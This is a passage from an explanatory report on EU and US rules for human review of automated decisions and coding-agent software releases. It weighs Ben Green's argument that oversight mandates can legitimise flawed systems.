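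The software release is the least regulated of the three. If a retailer's coding agent changes the checkout page, the change isn't a decision about an individual, so Article 22 doesn't apply. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms in the EU to test, approve and record every change to their computer systems. But it doesn't explicitly require a human to approve each change, so a firm might argue that an automated reviewer is enough if its managers have approved the process.

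A software release can also affect far more people than a single loan refusal. If a coding agent raises a bank's minimum credit score from 600 to 650, the bank may turn down thousands more applicants. The law gives each of them some protection, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve the change. The EU's revised product liability rules let consumers claim compensation without proving negligence if defective software injures them or destroys their personal data. Those rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

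### Does mandatory review make flawed systems look acceptable?

The legal scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these mandates can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people to oversee algorithms, which research suggests people do badly. He also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because the reviewer appears to deal with the faults. Like Elish, he warns that the reviewer can end up taking the blame.

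The experiments described earlier support his doubts about reviewers. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what would have happened without the mandate. Suppose a system wrongly recommends dismissing 50 employees, and reviewers catch seven of those errors (14%). If the company would have used the system anyway, the mandate saves seven jobs. If the company adopted the system only because the mandate made it look safe, and its managers would have wrongly dismissed 20 people on their own, then 43 people are wrongly dismissed, 23 more than without the mandate.

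Private employers seem closer to the first case, since many already use such systems without any mandate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for California's lawmakers, acknowledges that automated systems are far more efficient than people and work at far greater scale, but warns that relying on them for life-changing decisions without proper oversight can be hazardous. An employee whose company already uses such a system is better off with a weak check than with none. Green's argument applies more strongly to governments, which may need public approval before they adopt a system.

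Another reply is that reviewers have purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, and slowing the process down. A reviewer who misses many errors might still do some of these well. But the paper also criticises laws that add a human without deciding what that person should do, since someone correcting errors needs different information and more time than someone explaining decisions to customers.

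Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and he doesn't propose letting the systems run unsupervised. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. None of the general rules described here requires a company to measure what share of wrong decisions its reviewers catch. Article 14 comes closest by requiring a design that allows effective oversight, but a company could buy such a system, train its staff, and still not know how many wrong decisions they let through.
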